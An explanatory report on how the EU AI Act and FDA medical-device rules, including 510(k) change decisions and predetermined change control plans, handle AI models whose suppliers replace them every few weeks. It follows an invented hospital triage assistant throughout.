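# How assurance regimes handle frequent updates to AI model releases

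## What an approval covers and why a new version puts it in doubt

An assurance regime is the set of rules, evidence and reviewers that people use to judge whether a product is safe enough. An approval covers a specific configuration of the product (its hardware, software build and settings) for a stated use, based on stated evidence. If any of these changes, the approval may no longer apply, even if the product keeps its name and looks the same to users.

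The stated use is easy to forget because it can change when the code doesn't. Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, a company must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements, before selling a system the Act classes as high-risk. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes how this assessment ties the system to an intended purpose, technical documentation and any future changes the provider foresaw and documented. One of its examples of a change the assessment doesn't cover is a clinical tool that moves from "decision support" to "automated decision". The system then needs a new assessment, even if the software is identical.

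In medicine and aviation, changed software is approved version by version, which works as long as each version lasts much longer than its review. This is harder with products built on AI models, because suppliers replace the models every few weeks or months. When a new version arrives, most of the evidence is about the old one, but someone still has to decide whether to release the new version or rely on it.

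### A hospital triage assistant

In an invented example, a hospital offers its patients an AI assistant that asks about symptoms in a chat window and advises them to stay at home, book an appointment or seek emergency care. It handles 1,000,000 conversations a year. A software vendor built the assistant on a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other companies build products. The model's supplier replaces it about every seven weeks.

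A critical failure is an output or action that the people responsible have defined in advance as serious enough to block release by itself. For this assistant, it is a conversation in which the patient's messages describe a condition that the hospital's triage protocol classes as an emergency, but the assistant neither directs the patient to emergency care nor alerts a nurse before the conversation ends. The unit is the whole conversation, so an assistant that asks two more questions and then alerts the nurse has not failed. A false alarm is not a critical failure either. An assistant that sent everybody to the emergency department would therefore never commit a critical failure, so the hospital needs a separate limit on false alarms.

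Before each release, the vendor runs an adversarial suite, a stored set of 1,000 prompts designed to provoke critical failures. One prompt describes a heart attack as indigestion, and another mentions the signs of a stroke halfway through a request for a repeat prescription. The suite is a release gate, a test that a new version must pass before release. It is a zero-failure gate, meaning that a single critical failure blocks the version.

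With a replacement every 49 days, the hospital gets seven or eight new versions a year (365 ÷ 49 ≈ 7.4). Each version handles about 134,000 real conversations before it is replaced, or roughly 134 for every prompt in the suite.

### What a version name covers

Strictly, a model version is one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The deployed system that patients encounter has at least five other parts, which different people can change at different times.

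| Part | In the triage assistant | Who can change it | Does the model's version name cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The language model itself | Model supplier | Yes, if the name is pinned |
| System instructions | Standing text that sets out the assistant's role and when to escalate | Vendor | No |
| Filters | Classifiers that block some messages or answers | Supplier and vendor | Usually not |
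| Tools | The function that alerts a nurse | Vendor | No |
| Retrieved data | The triage protocol and clinic hours that the system looks up mid-conversation | Hospital | No |
| Sampling settings | Controls on how much chance enters the choice of each word | Vendor, within the supplier's limits | Usually not |

A pinned version is one that the supplier promises to keep unchanged under a fixed name. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *Model IDs and versioning* that it does not alter the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and ships any update under a new one. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can still change, and Anthropic acknowledges that such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour under the same ID. The supplier judges what is minor across all its customers, but the same change could matter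 more to a hospital, where a slightly stricter safety classifier might stop a message about an overdose before the model could respond to it.

Other names are aliases, pointers that the supplier can redirect. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that in July 2026 the name `gpt-5.6` routed requests to a model called `gpt-5.6-sol`. Readers can't tell from the form of a name whether it is an alias. `claude-sonnet-4-5` points to the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while the similar-looking `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a fixed snapshot. A purchasing contract could cite both without anyone noticing the difference.

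Conversely, one set of weights is sometimes released under two names. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on the same day in November 2026, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Mythos. Evidence about how often Fable's safeguards stop a dangerous request would not carry over to Mythos, even though the two are, strictly speaking, the same model version.

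A new model can also force a vendor to change parts of its system that it meant to leave alone. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists three sampling settings that the company removed from the October 2026 version of its programming interface, including temperature, the usual control on randomness. A request that includes any of them now returns an error, so a vendor that had tested its assistant at the least random setting could not repeat the test under the same conditions. TecAdmin adds that Fable 5.2 rejects any request that forces the model to use a particular tool. If the triage vendor had guaranteed escalation by forcing a call to the nurse-alert function, it would have to redesign that safeguard as well as retest it to move to Fable 5.2.

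### How often the model changes

An index from the research institute Epoch AI, which combines more than 50 benchmarks of language-model capability, shows how quickly new models overtake old ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. From February 2024 through June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it longest in that period, for 98 days.

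This figure covers the whole field, and a hospital does not change supplier every time the lead changes. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even though some rises are within the margin of error. A stricter count would moderately lengthen several of the periods in the lead. For a product built on one company's models, the time between that company's own releases matters more, and it is about the same. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol 49 days later, on 17 November, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks software lifetimes. Anthropic's earliest retirement dates fall a year after release, and they imply that it released five versions of its Opus model between 5 February and 22 September 2026, with gaps of 42 to 70 days and an average of 57.

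Broader counts suggest an even faster pace. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi-language news article, counts 44 major proprietary models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released in 2026 by 18 November, 12 of them in the preceding six weeks. The tally includes small, cheap variants as well as flagships, so no single product changes that often. It suggests, though, that releases have not slowed since Epoch's count ended in June.

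The hospital could stay on the version it approved for a while, in case a new one does worse at the hospital's tasks. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes the company's 2023 explanation that it lets customers pin a version because, although most metrics improve in a new model, "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". But pinned versions are eventually withdrawn. OpenAI moves its models from active to deprecated to shutdown, after which they no longer accept ordinary requests. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice. Its Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, received notice on 23 November 2026 for retirement on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later, and the recommended replacement is Opus 5.5. A customer who had stayed on Opus 4.5 would skip four intermediate versions. Pinning replaces seven or eight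 small decisions a year with roughly one large one, on a deadline set by the supplier.

Refusing every update is also a safety decision, because a model that never changes becomes less accurate over time. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, discusses dataset shift, the growing mismatch between the data developers trained a system on and the data it meets in use. For example, a diagnostic model that was accurate two years ago can begin to err after a hospital replaces its record-keeping software or a wealthier population moves into the district.

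### Update opacity

Even a beneficial update can harm the people who work with the system. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and receives diagnosis x. After an update, the doctor enters the same details for a second patient, identical in every relevant respect, and receives diagnosis y. The newer model's answer is not necessarily better. Hatherley calls this problem "update opacity", meaning that users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's reasoning or behaviour. It differs from the familiar "black box" problem of why a model gave a particular answer, because explaining either diagnosis alone may not explain why the two differ.

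Users learn by experience when to trust a system, and an update can do practical harm by making that experience misleading. Hatherley cites a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues in which the accuracy of people working with a model fell sharply after an update and recovered only as they relearned its behaviour. He does not say how long relearning takes in a hospital. If it took several weeks, nurses working with a model that changes every seven weeks would spend much of the year relearning it.

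Ferrario and Hatherley use a hypothetical stroke-triage system to show why this is a problem for regulators. Eight months into its use, new firmware on the hospital's scanners alters the images, and the provider retrains the model to compensate. Overall accuracy rises slightly and nothing triggers a new conformity assessment. But the system now recommends transfer to a specialist centre more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendations flip more often in borderline cases. Four days later, a junior doctor who knows none of this keeps a patient under observation when the patient needed a transfer. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

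Their remedy is a threshold for telling users. The provider measures the system on a fixed list of dimensions (accuracy, robustness, performance for particular groups of patients and so on), which gives a list of numbers m(t) at any time t. If those numbers fall into a worse band, the matter goes back to the assessors. If they stay in the same band, the provider must still disclose the update whenever

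Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

where t₀ is the date of deployment, tᵢ the date of the update, Δ a measure of distance (the sum of the absolute differences would do) and ε a limit chosen in advance for that system.

The rule is a proposal supported by a worked illustration rather than a field trial, and it has at least two weaknesses. It can detect changes only in what someone chose to measure. If overall accuracy were the only dimension, the rule would miss the change for elderly stroke patients. It also compares each update with the system as first deployed, not with the previous version. If one update greatly changes the assistant's behaviour and the next reverses that change, the rule doesn't require disclosure of the second update because the measurements are again close to their original values. Staff who have adapted to the first update would still face a large change.

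### Three assumptions behind approving a change

An assessor who extends an old approval to a new version, without starting again from nothing, relies on some mixture of three assumptions.

One is that a change can be traced to the parts it affects. In conventional software, an engineer who rewrites the module that calculates doses can usually list the functions that call it and retest those. Engineers can't make such a list after retraining, because it adjusts weights throughout the model. Hatherley notes that even presenting the same training data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. If a supplier announces that a new version writes better computer code, the triage vendor therefore has no grounds to assume that the new version handles chest pain as the old one did.

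Another is that passing a test again is as informative as passing it the first time. The thousand prompts in the hospital's suite were informative when the vendor wrote them, because nobody knew how the model would respond. By the tenth release, the vendor may have adjusted the system instructions to fix the model's responses to those prompts, or copies of them may have entered a supplier's training data. A score of a thousand out of a thousand would then be weaker evidence of how the model handles emergencies that aren't in the suite.

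The remaining assumption is that evidence about the old version carries over to the new one. At the time of a switch, the evidence about the outgoing version of the triage assistant includes about 134,000 real conversations and any clinical studies the hospital ran. The incoming version has only its test results. How much the old evidence supports the new version depends on how similar the two are in the respects that affect missed emergencies, and a shared product name doesn't establish that similarity.

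How much a change weakens these assumptions depends on which part of the system changed. Correcting a list of clinic hours barely affects them. An edit to the system instructions can be read directly, but its effects still depend on the model and can surprise the person who made it. New weights, which the supplier delivers every seven weeks, put all three assumptions in doubt.

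## Deciding whether a changed medical device needs new approval

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device is the first to decide whether a change needs new approval, using criteria set by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the manufacturer decides that approval isn't needed, it records its reasons and releases the change. FDA investigators can ask to see that record, but a wrong decision may go unnoticed until long after the new version has reached patients.

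The test depends on how the device first reached the market. Most AI devices arrive through a 510(k), a notification in which the manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a 2026 preprint, counted 1,080 radiology submissions among the 1,394 on FDA's list of AI devices, and FDA had cleared nearly all of the 1,080 this way. A new kind of device with no predicate can take the De Novo route, and later changes to it generally follow the 510(k) rules. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), which has a stricter rule on changes.

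### The legal test for a new 510(k)

Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), a manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) before significantly changing a device's design, components, method of manufacture or intended use. A change is significant if it "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or greatly alters the intended use.

FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) tells manufacturers to assess the risks of a change before they look at test results. If that assessment shows that the change could have a significant effect, the manufacturer must submit a 510(k), even if the new version then passes every routine test. Test results can only add a reason to submit, because an unexpected result reopens an earlier decision not to. The vendor of the hospital's triage assistant therefore couldn't use a thousand passes out of a thousand to justify skipping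 the submission.

FDA also considers a new 510(k) likely to be necessary when a company changes a device to improve clinical outcomes significantly or to reduce a known risk. This can delay a fix that patients need, but a change big enough to bring a large benefit could also do harm that the company didn't expect.

### FDA's questions about changed software

FDA's 2017 guidance turns the legal test into a flowchart. It starts with two questions that let a company stop early.

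The company first asks whether it made the change solely to strengthen cybersecurity. It probably doesn't need a new 510(k) for a patch that closes a security hole and affects nothing else, or for an extra passcode for remote logins. If the engineers find any side effect on the rest of the device, they have to continue through the flowchart.

Next, the company asks whether the change only returns the device to the specification that FDA last cleared. FDA gives the example of two laboratory analysers with nearly the same fault. Their software keeps records of the chemicals it uses, and once its table is full it wrongly merges new records with old ones. In the first analyser, the requirement was sound but a programmer failed to follow it, so the company can correct the code and document the fix. In the second, the requirement itself was badly worded, so the company has to write a new specification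 as well as new code, and must go on to the next question.

The exemption for changes that only return a device to its cleared specification is hard to use for a trained model. Nobody specifies how the model should respond to every possible message, so a vendor that retrains it to fix one bad answer can seldom claim to have merely restored the product FDA cleared.

The next step in the flowchart concerns harm. A new 510(k) is likely to be necessary if the change creates or alters a hazard or one of its causes, the resulting harm could be serious, and the cleared device doesn't already control that hazard effectively. Serious harm includes death, permanent impairment and an injury that needs professional medical treatment. In one of FDA's examples, a manufacturer adds a new calculated measure to a monitor of electrical activity in the brain. An error in the calculation could mislead a doctor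 into a wrong diagnosis, and nothing in the cleared monitor guards against that error, so the manufacturer should submit a new 510(k). Removing a measure that doctors don't use, by contrast, adds no new risk.

A company must also ask whether a change creates or alters a risk control, a feature that prevents serious harm. FDA gives the example of a surgical robot that stops when its two sets of position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. The manufacturer widens the tolerance because the robot often stops unnecessarily. The manufacturer concludes from its own analysis that the wider tolerance is safe, but FDA would still expect a new 510(k) because the change loosens a control that the cleared robot relied on. Adding a backup to a control that already works probably wouldn't require one.

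The last question is whether the change could significantly affect clinical functions, or performance specifications directly tied to the intended use. FDA lists response time, reliability and limits of operation among these specifications.

Suppose that FDA had cleared the hospital's triage assistant through a 510(k). The questions might then sort its changes like this:

| Change to the triage assistant | Question that decides | Likely result |
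|---|---|---|
| A patch closes a security hole in the patient login page | Cybersecurity only? Yes | Keep a record |
| A fix restores nurse alerts that a coding error had stopped at weekends | Return to specification only? Yes | Keep a record |
| The assistant starts to advise patients on skipping doses of a medicine | New risk of serious harm? Yes | New 510(k) |
| The vendor makes nurse alerts harder to trigger, to reduce false alarms | Altered risk control? Yes | New 510(k) |
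| A cheaper set-up takes a minute to answer instead of five seconds | Clinical performance? Possibly | New 510(k) if the delay could affect care |
| The hospital's new logo appears on the chat window | None applies | Keep a record |

Replacing the model is harder to classify, because the vendor can't list the effects in advance. FDA notes that software failures tend to be systematic and that traditional statistics can't give their probability. It advises companies that can't estimate the overall probability of harm to judge the risk by severity alone. A missed heart attack can be fatal, so almost any change to how the assistant interprets symptoms would count as a potential cause of serious harm, however rare the error. The vendor would then have to show that controls already in the cleared product contain that risk.

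FDA also says that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm, one that directly serves the device's intended use, may need a new 510(k) even if the performance claims and documented risks stay the same, because the rewrite may affect performance indirectly. The agency warns that code without clear boundaries between modules carries more risk of unintended effects. It wrote this about conventional software, but the description fits a large neural network fairly well.

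A company must compare each changed device with the one FDA most recently cleared, not with last month's release, so it can't avoid the test by changing the product in small steps. If five updates in a row each reduce the share of emergencies the assistant catches by one percentage point, each step may look insignificant, but at the fifth update the company must assess the full five-point drop from the cleared version. A fixed starting point is right here because the company is deciding whether the old clearance still fits the product, although it was a weakness in Ferrario and Hatherley's disclosure rule.

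### High-risk devices and the European rule

Under 21 CFR 814.39(a), the manufacturer of a device with premarket approval must file a supplement to its original application for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, unless an exception applies. Unlike the 510(k) rule, this one does not include the word "significantly", and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) calls it the broader requirement. For a minor change to design, software or labelling, the company can ask for a "real-time" supplement, one of several kinds, which it and FDA review together in a meeting or similar forum. Changes too small for a supplement still go into periodic reports to FDA, whereas a 510(k) manufacturer records them only in its own file. FDA therefore receives more information about small changes to devices with premarket approval, such as implanted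 defibrillators, than about small changes to most AI software.

In the European Union, a notified body reviews substantial changes to the devices it has certified. Notified bodies are independent organisations that member states designate to assess products. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes change management under the EU's Medical Device Regulation as relying mainly on this oversight and the manufacturer's own quality system. It adds that the device rules have no direct equivalent of "substantial modification", the AI Act's trigger for a new assessment. A manufacturer whose product falls under both laws may therefore have to assess one update against two different tests, and only the AI Act expressly exempts changes that the provider defined in advance.

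### Predetermined change control plans

A company that retrains its model four times a year could need four new 510(k)s, and it couldn't lawfully sell each changed version until FDA cleared it. To avoid this, FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in a 2019 discussion paper. In the plan, a manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the company can make the listed changes without a new submission.

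Congress gave the idea a statutory basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change that would otherwise need a new 510(k) or a PMA supplement doesn't need one if it is consistent with a plan that FDA has cleared or approved. FDA may attach conditions, such as performance requirements for the changes and a duty to notify if the device doesn't work as the plan intended. The agency published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and finalised it in December 2024. The current edition is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which recommends the same three parts as before. The statute isn't limited to AI, and the law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *AI as health care* that FDA's priorities for 2026 include finalising guidance on plans for medical devices generally.

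The first part of a plan is the description of modifications. The company lists each change, explains the reason for it, and states whether people or software will carry it out. It also states how often to expect updates, and whether all customers will get the same version or each hospital will get one adapted to its own patients. FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to verify, so "We will improve the model" would be too vague.

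The modification protocol sets out how the company will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers where new data will come from and how the company will keep training and test data apart. FDA expects test data to be independent of the training data, and generally to come from several sites other than those that supplied it.
- Retraining practices cover which parts of the model may change and what sets off a retraining. The trigger might be a certain quantity of new data, or signs that patients no longer resemble those in the original data.
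- Performance evaluation covers the study design, the measures and the acceptance criteria, the pass marks that the company fixes before it runs the test.
- Update procedures cover how the new version will reach users, what the company will tell them about it and, where applicable, how it will monitor the device in real use.

The FDA wants the company to address all four for every change on the list, and to link each change to a specific performance test. If the tests are less demanding than those for the original device, the company has to justify the difference.

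In the remaining part, the impact assessment, the company sets out the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the tests in the protocol will control those risks. For instance, retraining a skin-cancer detector on images from one group of hospitals might improve its performance on average but worsen it for patients with darker skin. The company would name that risk in the impact assessment and would need to include a test for it in the protocol.

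FDA authorises the plan as part of the device, so the agency has to be satisfied with every change the plan lists. If the company can't fix the plan's deficiencies during the review, it can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorised. Revising a plan later generally requires a new submission.

### Which changes qualify

FDA describes three types of change that may suit a plan. The first is an improvement in measured performance after retraining on new data from the same patient population, with the same type and range of input signal. The second is a change to the device's inputs or compatibility, such as accepting images from a new make of scanner. The third covers certain changes in how people use the device, such as a version for a specific group of patients within the population FDA had already authorised.

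The device must stay within its intended use. It should generally also stay within its indications for use, the conditions and patients for which FDA authorised it, because FDA believes it would struggle to judge most changes to those in advance. The agency will consider plans that let software retrain and update itself, but suggests that companies set limits on the automatic changes and discuss them with FDA first.

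FDA gives example scenarios for six kinds of product, including patient monitoring software. Suppose a monitor reads heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen in an intensive care unit and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its authorised plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model on new recordings of the same signals from the same kind of patient to reduce false alarms. The acceptance criteria require the new version to detect at least 95% of unstable episodes and raise fewer false alarms than the cleared version. After one retraining, the model detects 96% of episodes and false alarms fall by a third. If the company has followed the rest of the protocol, it can release the new version without sending FDA a new application. It updates the labelling as the plan requires and documents the change in its quality system.

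The engineers then find that the retrained model can often predict 15 minutes ahead that a patient will become unstable, and they want to add an early warning. The plan covers reducing false alarms but not adding predictions, so the early warning falls outside it, even though it could come from the same weights. The company has to go back to the ordinary questions about changed software. A new 510(k) is likely, because nurses would act on the warnings before a patient showed any sign of trouble, and a wrong prediction could lead to unnecessary treatment.

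A change listed in the plan can also fall outside it if the company doesn't follow the protocol. If the manufacturer had tested the retrained monitor at only two hospitals when the protocol required five, FDA would consider that a deviation, and the company would probably need a new submission before release.

### When a change misses its acceptance criteria

Suppose the retrained monitor detects 93% of unstable episodes, two points below the pass mark. The manufacturer can't release it under the plan. FDA lists failure to meet the performance criteria as an example of a deviation, and says that a deviation would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for products that a company may not sell. The agency can respond with seizure or an injunction.

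The company can leave the old version in use without deviating from the plan, which permits changes but doesn't require them. It can also submit the new version through the ordinary process and argue that 93% is good enough. It can't quietly lower the pass mark to 93%, because that would change the plan.

If a retrained model fails its test, the engineers can train another and try again, but a plan that fixes the pass mark also needs to limit the number of attempts, because each one is another chance for a weak model to pass by luck. Suppose each candidate is slightly too weak but has a 5% chance of passing because of which test cases were chosen. With ten candidates and a fresh test set for each, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Reusing one test set would instead let the engineers tune each candidate to its cases, the same weakness as in the hospital's thousand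 prompts.

It also matters what an updated device is compared against. Fibresolve, software for diagnosing idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a scarring disease of the lungs), has been through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The protocol also required checking before deployment that the new version was not inferior to the previous one in subgroups of patients.

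The comparison with the previous version catches declines that the fixed targets can miss. If a target were 80% and the old version had reached 92%, a new version at 84% would pass, although its performance would be eight points lower than doctors were used to.

FDA also guards against a long chain of changes it never reviewed. A company whose 510(k) names an updated device as its predicate must compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

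### How many manufacturers use the plans

Few AI-enabled medical devices have a predetermined change control plan so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) used FDA's databases to identify 794 AI-enabled devices that the agency authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had an authorised plan, and the first plan dated from the third quarter of 2023.

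The team also checked what the public can learn about each plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) states that 90% of the plans reported a list of modifications, 83% a modification protocol, 74% a way of notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. All four appeared in 72% of the plans. The impact assessment, in which a company has to discuss what could go wrong, was the part most often missing.

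Among devices with a notification plan, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions for use, 33% put a notice in the software's interface and 30% wrote to users directly (some used more than one method). A nurse who has used a product for a year has little reason to reread its instructions, so a company could follow its plan fully and still leave staff as uninformed as the junior doctor in Ferrario and Hatherley's stroke example.

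The preprint *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* points to similar gaps. It covers data up to April 2026 and identifies 34 radiology AI devices with a plan, 22 of which FDA cleared in 2025. The reviewers scored the public documentation on an eight-point scale based on FDA's guidance, and scores ranged from 0 to 8 with a mean of 5. Public information on how manufacturers would monitor performance was sparse, and the reviewers found no predefined level of decline that would trigger retraining.

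Both studies describe public summaries, which can leave out trade secrets. FDA may have seen a detailed monitoring plan that the summary omits. But a hospital choosing between two products usually has only the summary and would have to ask the manufacturer for the rest.

The counts are a little uncertain. For nine of the 34 radiology devices, FDA's database and the device's summary did not match, and the reviewers had to settle each case by hand. Dabek and colleagues may have missed some plans if they relied on the same database entries. The conclusion would hold despite a fairly large error, because another 20 plans would raise the share only from 5.4% to 7.9%.

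### Underused, or useful only for narrow changes?

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" for improving devices. They found the process generally accessible to manufacturers with different levels of experience, which suggests that companies don't have to be large or practised to manage it, and they conclude that some barriers remain unidentified. A surgeons' society argues in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* that without well-designed plans, repeated reviews could delay improvements that would benefit patients. FDA seems unlikely to remove the reviews. According to the radiology preprint, it recently refused a petition to exempt computer-aided detection devices from the 510(k) process.

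Timing may be one barrier, because a company has to write and defend the plan while it is trying to get its first version on the market. The plan helps only if the company later makes one of the changes it listed. When FDA objects to part of the plan, dropping the whole plan may be the quickest way to start selling. If this is the main barrier, the growth in radiology during 2025 could continue as companies learn what FDA accepts.

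The opposing case is that most manufacturers have little use for a plan, because it suits only changes they can describe in advance. FDA's recommendations support this view, since the agency prefers a few specific changes and is reluctant to include new indications. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or "unrestricted model replacement". In the radiology preprint, most of the planned changes were retraining on new data, wider compatibility and optimisation of the algorithm. A manufacturer can foresee these changes when it controls both the model and the data.

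The 5.4% figure can't settle the matter because it covers every new AI device, including those whose makers never meant to retrain them. A better measure, which neither study reports, would be the share of 510(k)s and supplements for changed AI devices that concerned changes a plan could have covered. If most did, manufacturers are wasting a good deal of their own time and FDA's, but if few did, wider use of plans would save little.

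For products like the triage assistant, the narrower reading seems more accurate. Its vendor could write a sound plan for adding a language or retraining a small classifier on the hospital's own conversations. But every seven weeks the assistant gets a whole new model that another company designed and trained, and the vendor can't describe in advance how it will differ.

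## Medical devices built on a model that another company updates

The vendor of the triage assistant is responsible to FDA for the safety of the whole product, but the model's supplier decides when the model changes and how much to disclose about it. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Hall Render, notes that a device maker may know little about how the supplier trained or evaluated the model, or what limitations the supplier found. The model also affects what the finished product refuses to discuss and how it formats its answers. When a patient gets bad advice, the vendor may not be able to tell whether the model or the vendor's own instructions caused it.

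The FDA regulates medical devices, not AI models as such. A company that sells a general-purpose model therefore doesn't take on a device vendor's duties just because the vendor builds a device on that model.

### FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, FDA asked for public comment on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper changes no policy and sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications. FDA also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to adopt the paper's ideas. A vendor can use the paper to guess what reviewers may want in a few years, but can't cite it as a standard that its product meets.

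FDA would expect more evidence for higher-risk software, judging risk by how far the software directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account by a medical software consultancy, FDA places advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain near the high end of risk, even though such advice is only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't lower the risk. The triage assistant gives this kind of advice.

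The maker would have to test the finished device as patients will use it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that test results for the foundation model alone are unlikely to be enough, because the device's instructions, retrieved data, safeguards and user interface also affect its performance.

Testing would begin with benchmarking, which means running the device through standard tests outside patient care. FDA proposes ten elements, and a maker would use those that suit its device. The right-hand column gives example checks for the triage assistant.

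| Group | Element | A possible check on the triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies and escalating | How many messages pass before it escalates when symptoms get worse? |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Can a patient talk it into recommending a prescription drug? |
| Safety | Uncertainty and deferral to clinicians | Does it sound certain when medical guidance is contested? |
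| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Does its advice change correctly if the patient is pregnant? |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Does it ask about arm pain before it settles on indigestion? |
| Clinical proficiency | Quantities and measurements | Does it question a body temperature of 60°C? |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Can a patient who reads poorly follow the advice? |
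| Generalisability | Robustness and reproducibility | Does it give the same advice when the patient rewords the symptoms? |
| Generalisability | Performance in subgroups | Does it miss more emergencies among speakers of some dialects? |
| Agentic | Planning and use of tools | Does it notice when the nurse-alert function returns an error? |

Benchmarks can't fully predict what happens with real patients, so FDA would add a step called clinical confirmation. It describes five approaches, in rising order of rigour:

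- running the device on past patients' data;
- shadow deployment, in which the device processes live cases but its outputs don't affect care;
- conversations with actors trained to play patients;
- review of real cases by clinicians;
- a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

FDA says that not every device would need a prospective study. A six-month study would be a poor fit for the triage assistant, because the supplier would replace the model three times before the study ended. Shadow deployment is faster, but in a chat product the new model's questions never reach the patient, whose next message answers the old model's question. The vendor therefore can't see how a whole conversation with the new model would have gone, which it needs to know to count critical failures.

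### Approving each change

FDA suggests using premarket benchmark results as a baseline. After a change to the model, the instructions or another component, the maker would rerun those benchmarks on the device and look for signs that safety or effectiveness had declined.

An AI-enabled medical device can change because its maker modifies it, its model evolves, or another company updates the foundation model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is considering a range of controls for all of these changes. The lightest would require the maker only to document the change in its own quality system, while the strictest would require FDA's authorisation before the maker puts the change into use. FDA hasn't decided which controls would apply to which changes, and it asks the public about supplier updates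 in a separate question.

It also mentions predetermined change control plans as a possible route, but notes that makers may find it hard to specify changes to generative AI in advance. The triage vendor could still describe the tests that any new model must pass. Whether a plan could cover supplier updates may therefore depend on whether FDA would accept a detailed test protocol instead of a detailed description of the change. FDA would then rely on those tests alone for evidence about the new model.

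### Master files

FDA already has device master files, which let one company give FDA confidential information that another company can refer to in its own application. The discussion paper raises the idea of voluntary master files for foundation models. A supplier could describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in health care and its results for different groups of patients. It could also commit to giving notice of updates. A device maker with the supplier's permission could then refer FDA to the file.

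FDA's reviewers would learn more about the model this way, but the device maker might not. Hall Render notes that the supplier wouldn't have to disclose the file's contents to each maker. The triage vendor could therefore refer FDA to a list of known failures that the vendor itself had never read. It would have to find those failures through its own tests. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and the vendor would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

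FDA recognises that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks suppliers might take part to attract device makers as customers. That seems more plausible for a supplier that wants a large health business than for one that earns most of its money elsewhere. A supplier that replaced its model every seven weeks would also have to revise the file that often, or FDA would be reading about a model that the device no longer used.

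### Less certainty before marketing, more monitoring afterwards

Device makers would see the most change if FDA sometimes agreed to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks, provided the maker monitors the device more closely once it is on sale. FDA asks whether it should do this. The maker might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for gradual declines in performance.

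The main argument for shifting from premarket testing to monitoring is that premarket tests can't capture what happens to a device afterwards. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists updates by the model's supplier among the changes such tests would miss. Innolitics calls a premarket study a snapshot of one model version, which a company has to pay for before it has earned anything. In its view, monitoring would cost companies less and give FDA more evidence, including evidence of failures nobody had predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers and has urged FDA to make this shift since 2024. It therefore has an interest in the outcome, but its point about snapshots is a good one.

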